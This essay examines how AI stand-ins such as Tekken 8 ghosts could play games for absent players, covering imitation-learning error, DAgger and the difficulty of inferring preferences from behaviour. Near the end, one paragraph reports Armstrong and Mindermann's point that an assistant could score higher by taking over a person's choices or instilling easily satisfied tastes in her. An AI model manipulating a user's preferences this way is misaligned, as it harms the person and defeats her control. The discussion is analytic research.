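The designers added rules for situations where a Shadow has too little data. If it has fewer than three matches against a character, it imports data from another character, which Neal says leaves it competent but not very like its owner. It also guesses how to interrupt combos it has never seen, with a fixed success rate of 33%, and guesses less as it learns its owner's responses. The designers also limited Shadows to human reaction times, so a Shadow can't defend by reacting faster than its owner could.

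Shadows fight in survival matches, in direct challenges and for places on leaderboards. They copy their player's dropped combos and missed chances to punish an attack, so Neal's main advice for improving a Shadow is to become a better player. Microsoft's store page still advertised the feature in May 2024.

### Ghosts that their owners can correct

*Tekken 8* has the best-documented stand-ins among current games, called ghosts. According to Siliconera, a ghost learns from its owner's online matches and from a single-player mode. Dot Esports reports that it learns while the owner plays and picks up habits as small as which combos the owner tends to drop. Other players can fight the ghost when its owner is absent. Promotional material such as Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8* says that ghosts become more accurate the more their owners play, but gives no figure for how often a ghost does what its owner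 would have done.

The learning method is also unclear. Automaton's *Tekken's Katsuhiro Harada wants future fighting games, including Tekken, to be freed* summarises a 2024 talk in which the series' director said that ghosts use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation from the rewards that follow. A ghost rewarded for winning would learn whatever play wins, whether or not its owner plays that way. To copy its owner, it would have to be rewarded for matching the owner's actions. The article doesn't specify which reward the ghosts get.

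In 2025, the publisher gave owners more control in three steps:

- Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8 Patch Notes v1.13* (2025) introduced matches between two ghosts in March. Before a match, the owner can make her ghost aggressive, defensive or balanced.
- In May, Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8 Patch Notes v2.01* (2025) let owners switch learning off and delete what a ghost had learned.
- In June, Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8 Patch Notes v2.02* (2025) added six commands that an owner can give during some ghost battles, such as attacking with throws. A ghost can only obey if it has already learned the action. In some matches, she can also mark an action with "NICE!" or "Don't do that!", which makes it more or less frequent.

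A player who always attacks low can use these ratings to mark the habit as unwanted if it comes from carelessness, or to encourage it if she enjoys it. She has to be watching her ghost to rate its actions, and she can't rate them in the online ghost battles, which don't support learning.

The game still had ghosts in 2026, when an update kept existing ghost data but applied each character's new strengths and weaknesses to it, according to Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8 Patch Notes v3.00* (2026). For example, the update stopped one class of powerful attack from pinning opponents against a wall. A ghost that had learned to follow that attack with a wall combo would no longer get the chance, and would need new examples from its owner.

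Some owners have died and can never provide them. Automaton reports that a player asked Harada's team how to keep his dead brother's ghost permanently, and GamesRadar+'s *After preserving the AI ghost of a fan's late brother* describes the ghost as preserved. The recorded habits stay the same, but later updates can change the moves they were built on.

### How small errors add up

A stand-in has to continue from its own move, whereas the models in the chess studies returned to the player's real game after every guess. If the stand-in takes a corner too wide and ends up on the grass, it has to get back to the track, but a good driver's recordings contain few examples of that. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

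Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a game has T decisions, each of which can cost at most 1. Let ε be the average probability that the program departs from the player's choice, measured in situations that she herself reached. Compared with her own play, the program's expected extra cost is then at most:

εT²

If each mistake affected only the decision where it happened, the limit would be εT. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 decisions, that is 0.001 × 200, or 0.2. With compounding, the limit is 0.001 × 200², or 40, which is 200 times as high.

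The square comes from multiplying the chance of a mistake by the number of decisions it can affect. Over 200 decisions, the program has at most a 20% chance of going wrong, and a mistake can lose all 200, so the average loss is at most 40 decisions. It reaches 40 if all the risk lies in the first decision and the program never recovers. If the risk is the same at every decision and the program still never recovers, the average loss is about 19.

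| Decisions | Limit without compounding | Worst case with compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

By 1,000 decisions, the limit is so loose that it allows every decision to be wrong. A *Civilization* player who leaves at turn 150 may have up to 310 turns remaining. At a modest guess of ten decisions a turn, her stand-in would have to make up to 3,100 decisions.

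Mistakes do less lasting damage in games with short rounds, because a new round puts both fighters back at the start. If 200 decisions fall into ten rounds of 20, the worst case drops from 40 to 4. Strategy games have no such reset, so a city lost at turn 160 is still lost at turn 300. This difference may be one reason why released stand-ins appear in fighting and racing games.

### Why an absent player cannot correct the errors

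The usual remedy is to collect examples from the situations that the program gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Train the program on the player's recorded decisions.
2. Let it play, and record the situations it reaches.
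3. Ask the player what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the recordings, train the program again and repeat.

The error rate ε is now measured in the situations the program reaches rather than those the player reached. If a single mistake adds a loss of at most u when the player takes over afterwards, the total extra loss over T decisions is at most uεT. For a mistake that takes the equivalent of five decisions to repair, an error rate of 0.1% over 200 decisions gives a limit of 1 instead of 40.

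The researchers tested DAgger on steering in *Super Tux Kart*, an open-source racing game. A program that learned only from a person's laps kept falling off the track. More laps did not help, because they were too similar to teach the program how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program stopped falling off.

DAgger needs the player to say what she would do in the situations the stand-in reaches, so the stand-in can't use it while she is away. A model of her could supply those actions instead, but a model trained on the same recordings has the same gaps. A strong game-playing engine could supply actions that recover from mistakes, though in its own style rather than hers.

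Before leaving, a player could watch her *Civilization* stand-in play 20 turns on a copy of her match and correct it. *Tekken 8*'s ratings come close to this, since the owner judges actions in situations her ghost has reached. But a rating contains less information than a demonstration. If the ghost had 20 possible moves, rating one "Don't do that!" still leaves 19.

### What one trained agent did with thousands of players' habits

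A stand-in that never gets lost may still not play like any particular person. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study, examined this in *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight over power cells. The study drew on more than 100,000 games and compared people with an agent trained to imitate them.

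The agent was a neural network that took the last 128 screen images as input and predicted which buttons and joystick positions the player would use next. It learned from 57,661 recordings, or about 7,900 hours of play. It then played 600 one-minute stretches, starting from situations in real games.

They compared behaviour at moments when a player could do either of two things. For example, when a player was approaching a nearby enemy who had more than half their health left, the researchers counted how often she went on to hurt the enemy and how often she moved away. Like the lists of options in Lu and colleagues' shooting game, this takes account of what the player could do.

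The fighting comparison covered 123 people, each of whom had played at least three games as a character called Daemon, and 116 runs of the agent. Everyone fled more often than they fought. Some people were clearly more aggressive than others, but nearly all of the agent's runs looked alike. Fleeing may have seemed more common than it was, because moving away from an enemy is easier than landing a blow.

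People also differed in how often they explored instead of heading straight for an objective. The agent was about equally likely to do either, and its runs didn't separate into explorers and non-explorers. People playing Daemon spent about 44% of the time alone and the rest with allies, while the agent spent about 70% of its time alone.

The agent's uniformity is unsurprising, because all 116 "players" were the same network, trained on everyone's recordings at once. Suppose half the players flee from a certain fight 90% of the time and the other half 30%. A program that learns from all of them together may flee 60% of the time in every run, which matches neither group. The agent's runs were also much shorter than people's games. The study therefore shows that a pooled model is a risky stand-in for a player, but it doesn't show that a copy of one person would lose her style. Tuning a model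 to one player, as the chess researchers did, is one way to avoid the problem.

Sharma and colleagues also found no link between a person's style and their score, so a stand-in could score as well as its owner while playing nothing like them. Style also depended on the character. Twenty-three people had played at least three games both as Daemon and as another character, ZeroCool. Of the 16 who tended to flee as Daemon, 56% also tended to flee as ZeroCool, and of the seven who tended to fight as Daemon, 57% fled as ZeroCool. In this small group, knowing how someone played one character did not help predict how they would play the other. A program that fills gaps with data from another character, as Shadows do, could easily get the owner's style wrong.

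### When help takes away the game

A player may not want even a good copy of herself to play the game for her. Someone playing *Civilization* alone can save the match and come back to it. A player needs a stand-in only if other people are waiting or if she would rather skip the next part.

In *Games*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguishes people who play because they value winning from those who try to win because they value the struggle. A player who wants the achievement for a cultural victory may be glad that the program won it for her. A player who was enjoying a close race with a rival loses what she cared about, even if the program makes every move she would have made. Both players try to win, so their moves may look the same.

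For the second player, a stand-in should act more like a caretaker. It could defend her cities and continue her research, but leave wars, alliances and the final steps to victory until she returns. She may lose some of her lead. If she plays for close contests, she may not mind, and she would rather return to a slightly worse position at turn 200 than to a message that she won at turn 190.

The released stand-ins mostly avoid this problem because they play extra matches, rather than ones the owner would have played. The owner's friends can race her Drivatar or fight her ghost, and she can still play as much as she likes. Harada suggests that a good enough ghost could also give people an opponent at their own level, in which case they would still be playing the game themselves.

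### Handing over only the dull parts

*Civilization IV* lets a player delegate individual tasks. She can automate the workers that build farms, mines and roads, and set them to leave existing improvements or forests alone. She can also put a governor in charge of a city and set it to emphasise food, production or research. Neither program infers anything about her; she chooses what to delegate and states her preferences with a few settings.

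Handing only some tasks to the AI suits players who still want to play, because they can keep the parts they enjoy. Someone who likes planning wars may be happy never to place another farm. Staying in the game also lets players limit the damage from the AI's mistakes. A player who checks her workers every 20 turns and corrects any mistakes divides a long series of decisions into short ones, much as separate rounds do in a fighting game.

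Delegating one domain is difficult because domains affect each other. If a player tells a governor to emphasise research at turn 150 and plans an invasion for turn 180, the governor may still favour research when she needs soldiers. A stand-in for the whole match could coordinate cities and armies if it had information about the invasion, but she has to change a city governor's settings herself whenever her plans change.

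A governor that learned from her could reduce that work, and it would have an advantage over a full stand-in because she would still be playing. Whenever she overruled it, she would show it what she wanted in a situation it had helped create, which is the kind of example DAgger needs. She could also explain that she wanted soldiers this time because of the invasion, before the governor inferred that she had lost interest in research.

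## Why play alone does not settle what a player wants

A player who switches from building libraries to training soldiers may want something new, or she may want the same thing as before and have misjudged how to get it. A city governor that watches her for longer may still be unable to tell which. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even an observer who knew what someone would do in every situation could not rule out any preferences without assuming something about how she chooses.

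They describe a person by two parts. A reward function R gives a number for how much she values each action in each situation. A planner p turns that reward function into a policy π, her action in every situation. The planner contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function together explain her play if

p(R) = π

The observer knows only the player's policy π, which does not determine her reward function R. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and returns π anyway, and that pair fits her play exactly.

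### Three players behind one match

In one recorded match, a player builds a temple instead of a barracks, stays at peace with a weak neighbour, and saves for a theatre instead of building walls around a border town. For each choice, the table gives invented values for the move she made and the one she passed up.

| Her choice | Wants culture | Wants the opposite | Wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
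| Temple, not barracks | 3 against 1 | −3 against −1 | 0 against 0 |
| Peace, not an attack | 2 against −2 | −2 against 2 | 0 against 0 |
| Theatre, not walls | 4 against 1 | −4 against −1 | 0 against 0 |

Three players make the same moves in this match and would do so again in the next. The first always chooses the move with the higher value for her goals, the second always chooses the one with the lower value for hers, and the third has no goals and follows her habits.

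A program that only predicts her moves can use any of these explanations, but a program that plays in her place needs the right one. For the first player, it should build more temples, and for the second, it should attack the neighbour. For the third, all moves, including resigning, are equally good.

Watching more matches doesn't help distinguish between explanations that predict the same play. In the earlier example, a culture player with β = 1 builds the temple with probability 0.88. A perverse player with the opposite values and β = −1 builds it with the same probability, and so can a player acting out of habit. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all three explanations by the same number after every temple, so their relative probabilities never change.

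Armstrong and Mindermann add a fourth explanation, in which the reward function gives 1 to whatever the player did and 0 to everything else. Under this explanation, she is perfectly rational by definition and every blunder was intentional. An AI playing in her place to maximise this reward would copy all her mistakes.

A stand-in also has no safe way to play without knowing which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one achieved. If the worst possible regret is 100 points, then however the stand-in plays, it falls at least 50 points short under some reward function.

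### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this rule does not exclude the perverse player, even though such a player sounds contrived. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function.

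Suppose the shortest description of everything a player would do is a million bits long. Any explanation of her play consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function reproduces her play. The instruction to do so is short, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. The explanation that she follows habits is barely longer than that, because its planner is just the description of her play and its reward function is zero, so it is among the simplest. The explanation that she is perverse is only two minus signs longer than the explanation that she is competent.

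The sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it has to specify which of her moves were mistakes and how large each mistake was. If it is 100 bits longer, and each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, though they prove the rest of their argument. They support the conjecture with research on how people judge rationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's choices has to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Calling an unwalled town a blunder or a fair risk is a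 judgement of this kind, so the recording doesn't contain it.

The simplicity result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign or looking up the best move are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single 0, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting running time as well as length doesn't pick out the sensible explanation either.

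The theorem assumes that the observer has a perfect record of the player's behaviour but cannot see how the player thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show what seeing the player's reasoning could add. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence has persuaded her that his hand is better. The same call fits both aims, though they are opposites here. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether she had calculated the odds from the cards or judged Bob's hand from his manner, but nobody can yet inspect a person's reasoning that way.

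People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, such as which aims are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A program needs such assumptions too, though the theorem doesn't show how many. A designer can exclude the perverse player with a single assumption, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. It is harder to write down an assumption that separates a player's tastes from her mistakes.

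### What a perfect player leaves open

Suppose the program could assume that she never makes a mistake. It would still not know her reward function. Some of the remaining uncertainty is trivial, because adding the same amount to every reward, or doubling them all, changes nothing she would do. But Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious change that also leaves the best play the same. It adds this to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′:

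γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each situation. In effect, the player gains extra reward on entering a situation and loses it again on leaving. This is called reward shaping, because programmers use it to guide a learning program with early rewards.

The next table shows a short game with two routes to victory. Rewards are not discounted, and the potential is 8 in states where the player has an army and 0 in all others.

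| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build a theatre | 2 | 2 |
| Win by culture | 8 | 8 |
| Total for the culture route | 10 | 10 |
| Raise an army | 0 | 8 |
| Win by conquest | 6 | −2 |
| Total for the conquest route | 6 | 6 |

The original player likes both the culture victory and the military victory, and doesn't care about having an army. The shaped player loves having an army but slightly dislikes using it to win. Both take the culture route because it is worth 10 to them, while the military route is worth 6.

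The difference is harmless if the same player returns to the same game, because a stand-in using either reward function will choose culture. But if new rules ended the match after one step, the original player would build the theatre, which is worth 2 to them, rather than raise an army, which is worth 0. A stand-in with the shaped reward would raise the army, because that reward values the army at 8 and the theatre at 2.

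A new map or a stronger stand-in can have the same effect. If she never had the skill to take a rival's capital, her play may be weak evidence of whether she would want it. A stand-in that can take it has to rely on a part of the reward function that her matches never tested. Such cases are a main reason to use a preference model, and they are also where a wrong reward function does the most damage.

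A player who sometimes picks the worse move reveals a little more, because the frequencies show how strongly she prefers one move to another. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits such a player:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × the expected value of ν(s′)

π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a, and ν can be any function of the situation and the turn, as long as it is zero at the end of the match. For the player who builds temples 88% of the time and barracks 12%, the logarithms are −0.13 and −2.13, which recovers the temple's lead of 2 in total value. But ν is another potential, so it can still shift value between a move and what follows from it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that behaviour alone fixes the reward only up to a potential.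 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that leave the best play intact.

### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

The usual solution is to give the program a model of the mistakes players make, so that it can correct for them when it infers what players want. The model can include choosing at random sometimes, planning only a few turns ahead, or overestimating the chances of success.

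Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A program that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes will infer that she wanted to be on time. One that assumes people overvalue immediate pleasures may infer that she enjoys writing through the night. A *Civilization* player who starts a long monument project too early could likewise be underestimating how long it will take.

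A player's errors can even be evidence of what she wants, if we make the right assumption about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who has to pass a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so we can't infer her preference from her behaviour, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better.

However, a slightly wrong assumption can rule out the player's true goals. Suppose a player values gold and science equally and looks 20 turns ahead. She can build a market, which earns 2 gold a turn from the start, or a library, which produces nothing for 15 turns and then 6 science a turn. She builds the market. If the value of gold is set at 1, what the program infers about the value of science depends on how far ahead it assumes she looks.

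| Assumed planning range | Market yields | Library yields | Inferred value of science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns (correct) | 40 gold | 30 science | below 1.33 |
| 25 turns | 50 gold | 60 science | below 0.83 |
| 50 turns | 100 gold | 210 science | below 0.48 |

An error of five turns is enough to exclude the true value of 1. Similar choices in later matches would only make the program more certain of the wrong answer, and its output might not reveal the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites findings by Skalse and Abate and by Hong and colleagues that inferred rewards can be highly sensitive to such errors.

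Some errors in a program's model of how a player chooses do less damage than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a player acts as if she had a reward function close to her real one, a program using the reward learned from her does about as well in new environments as she would. If the program has only misjudged how randomly she chooses, all the inferred rewards are too large or too small by the same factor. But the result doesn't cover players who never choose at random, and it requires that one reward function close to her real one explain her behaviour in every environment. A player who plans only a short way ahead may not meet that condition.

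The log may also lack something the player knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that missing observations can make good decisions look like errors, which distorts the inferred reward. If an ally promised over voice chat to guard the border town, leaving it unwalled was sensible, but the log shows only the missing wall. They look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the player's actions look optimal.

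Novices pose another problem, because most methods assume that a player's policy stays the same, and a novice's changes as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning. A new player may build barracks early on because she doesn't yet know what temples do, so those barracks should count for less than later ones as evidence of what she wants.

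### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner along with the reward. Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and predicted moves. They tested it on 12 simulated demonstrators in small mazes with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One demonstrator was optimal. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, overcautious, prone to temptation, or partly random in their choices.

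The program had to assume that the demonstrator planned in the same way in all the mazes. A perverse planner can also be consistent across mazes, so the program also needed either some mazes with known rewards or a network that started out close to optimal planning.

The researchers then let a perfect planner act on each inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner earned. They also tested how well the program predicted moves after the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same.

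| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Reward earned, all 12 | Reward earned, optimal one | Moves predicted, optimal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
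| Exact calculation, assumed optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The program with no starting assumption predicted moves best but inferred a nearly worthless reward. The exact calculation inferred the most useful reward, even though it predicted moves worst. Several moves are often equally good in these mazes, which lowers the prediction scores, but a difference this large is still a reason for caution in the rest of player modelling. Most of the chess and dungeon studies judged their models by how many moves they matched, and a program can score well on that measure without inferring anything about what the player wants.

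Shah and colleagues, who used no human demonstrators, conclude that the inaccuracy of a learned planner outweighs the benefit of adapting to people's biases. Their results support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation always beat the planner that had learned from known rewards. For five of the six noisy demonstrators, the exact calculation did worse than that planner, sometimes earning under 10% of the reward. People are noisy too, so the case for learning may be stronger than the researchers suggest, although an exact calculation that allowed for noise might have done better than the learned planner.

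Assigned quests, which supplied the labels in Gold's game, could also supply the known rewards. If a player on such a quest always walks into the same ambush, a program can learn that she overlooks ambushes and allow for this when she chooses her own goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes using tasks with known rewards to learn directly how behaviour relates to rewards, without first fitting a model of the person. Both approaches assume that a player makes the same kinds of mistake on her own projects as on assigned ones, but she might, for example, be careless in war and meticulous about research.

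### Changing the rules and watching again

A game can also vary the situation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes someone who always takes the shortest path to square x in a maze. She may care only about x, or she may also like square y, which lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls shows that she likes y too. In another layout, she goes to y when it is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away. If each step of delay lowers a reward's value by a fifth, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

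In *Civilization*, a designer could switch off the cultural victory for one match and see what a player who had been pursuing it does instead. If she launches a space programme, she probably wanted to avoid war all along. If she invades her neighbour, she may have chosen culture because it was the easiest way to win.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proved how quickly such tests can work. They assume that a person has the same private reward function in every task, added to the task's known reward. If the program chooses the tasks, it can repeatedly halve the range of possible values. Suppose a player's dislike of starting a war is worth between 0 and 100 points to her. The program offers a 50-point bonus for declaring one. If she refuses, it offers 75 in the next match, and if she accepts, 25. After seven matches, it can estimate her dislike to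 within a point.

In Amin and Singh's proof, one specially built task tests every situation at once, so the number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of situations. No real strategy game allows such a task. Amin and Singh also consider a program that can choose only from a fixed set of maps. It picks the map that is sure to rule out the most remaining reward functions, and needs only slightly more matches than the best possible plan.

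The choice of map matters, because even unlimited evidence from a single map may not be enough to show what a player wants. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a reward function learned in one maze also works in a second, but one learned in the second can fail in the first. But a program doesn't always need to know the reward function completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that a reward function learned in environments with sufficiently different dynamics will carry over to new ones even if it isn't completely known.

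Amin, Jiang and Singh also cover a program that can't choose its tasks, which is closer to the position of a stand-in. It plays each task on its best guess. If it does noticeably worse than the person would have liked, she shows it the best play. The program keeps a region of possible reward functions, acts on the one at the centre and cuts away at least half of the region after each correction. It then encloses the rest in a new region of a simple shape, which gives back some of what it had cut. For d separate preferences and a tolerated loss of ε, it makes at most this many mistakes:

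2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε)

With the seven preferences of *Civilization IV*'s leaders and a tolerance of 0.1, the worst-case limit is 522 mistakes. A player whose matches are similar would see far fewer, but few players would keep a stand-in that they had to correct even 50 times, with a demonstration each time.

All of this assumes that she plays optimally to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching someone in more environments can't remove the ambiguity they describe. In the war bonus example, the perverse player can refuse 50 points and accept 75, just as the ordinary player does, if she dislikes both points and peace. The program can learn from her response to the bonus only if it can assume that she wants the bonus.

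### Asking her

A question can distinguish between explanations that fit all her past play. In the game with the two routes, the program could ask whether she would rather have the theatre or the army if the match ended after one step. Her answer would decide between the two reward functions, which no number of ordinary matches could do. A program that can list its remaining explanations can look for the situation where their predictions differ most and ask about that.

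A player's answer about what she wants is also behaviour, and a player who always acts against her own goals would answer wrongly. To use the answer, the program has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed how people described their values, as well as evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases. She may therefore report more reliably whether she likes war than whether she defends her towns badly.

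### Preferences that do not exist yet

Every method so far assumes that the player has a reward function to find. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that those preferences can change with time and context. For example, if the absent player gets her first offer of an alliance at turn 200, she may not yet have a preference for the stand-in to find.

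Preferences can also be incomplete. A player torn between saving an ally and finishing a monument may stay torn even if the monument comes with ten extra gold. If she had valued the two equally, she would now choose the monument. No reward function can represent this, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as ranges. If the ally is worth 40–60 and the monument 45–55, neither is clearly better, and adding ten to the monument gives 55–65, which still overlaps with the ally's range.

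Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Games may often qualify, since players are used to trading gold for science and science for soldiers. But a dislike of war or a sense of loyalty comes from outside the game, and a player may refuse to weigh it against other goals. For assistants with a wider role, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the target be the standards of a good assistant rather than the person's preferences.

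Perhaps the best answer came five years earlier from Armstrong himself, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He agrees that human preferences are contradictory, changeable, easy to manipulate and underdefined. But he thinks a program can build an adequate reward function out of partial preferences, which are clear judgements about a small piece of the world, such as preferring to go to the cinema with a friend rather than alone.

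Armstrong looks for these judgements in people's mental models of the world, because what people do and say can both mislead. The program then combines the judgements by default rules, which the person's views about her own preferences can override. It adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting more theatres, but combines preferences about her own identity, such as being someone who keeps her word, in a way that keeps any of them from losing too much. Armstrong wants a result that stays close to where the person started, and he doesn't claim it is the only right one.

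A default rule answers the objection that a program can't act on incomplete preferences. A program playing for someone has to make some move at turn 200, and the rule gives it one. But this doesn't show that the player would have made the same choice, and Armstrong's project depends on reading people's mental models, which no game can do. A program could at least collect partial preferences by asking the player about single cases, such as whether she would ever attack a city she trades with.

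An assistant can also change what the player wants. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a program that can either leave a person alone or take over her choices. If she makes mistakes, the program scores higher by taking over, even if it has inferred her reward function correctly. If it also assigns a small probability to the tastes it has instilled being really hers, it may score even higher by giving her tastes that are easy to satisfy. An advisor that persuaded a peaceful player to pursue easy conquests could then score each one as a success.

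Under Armstrong's approach, the AI would weigh what the player has said about treaties and neighbours, then answer the offer at turn 200. An AI held to the standards of a good stand-in might instead avoid binding her to an alliance she hasn't considered and put the neighbour off until she returns, which works only if the neighbour is willing to wait.
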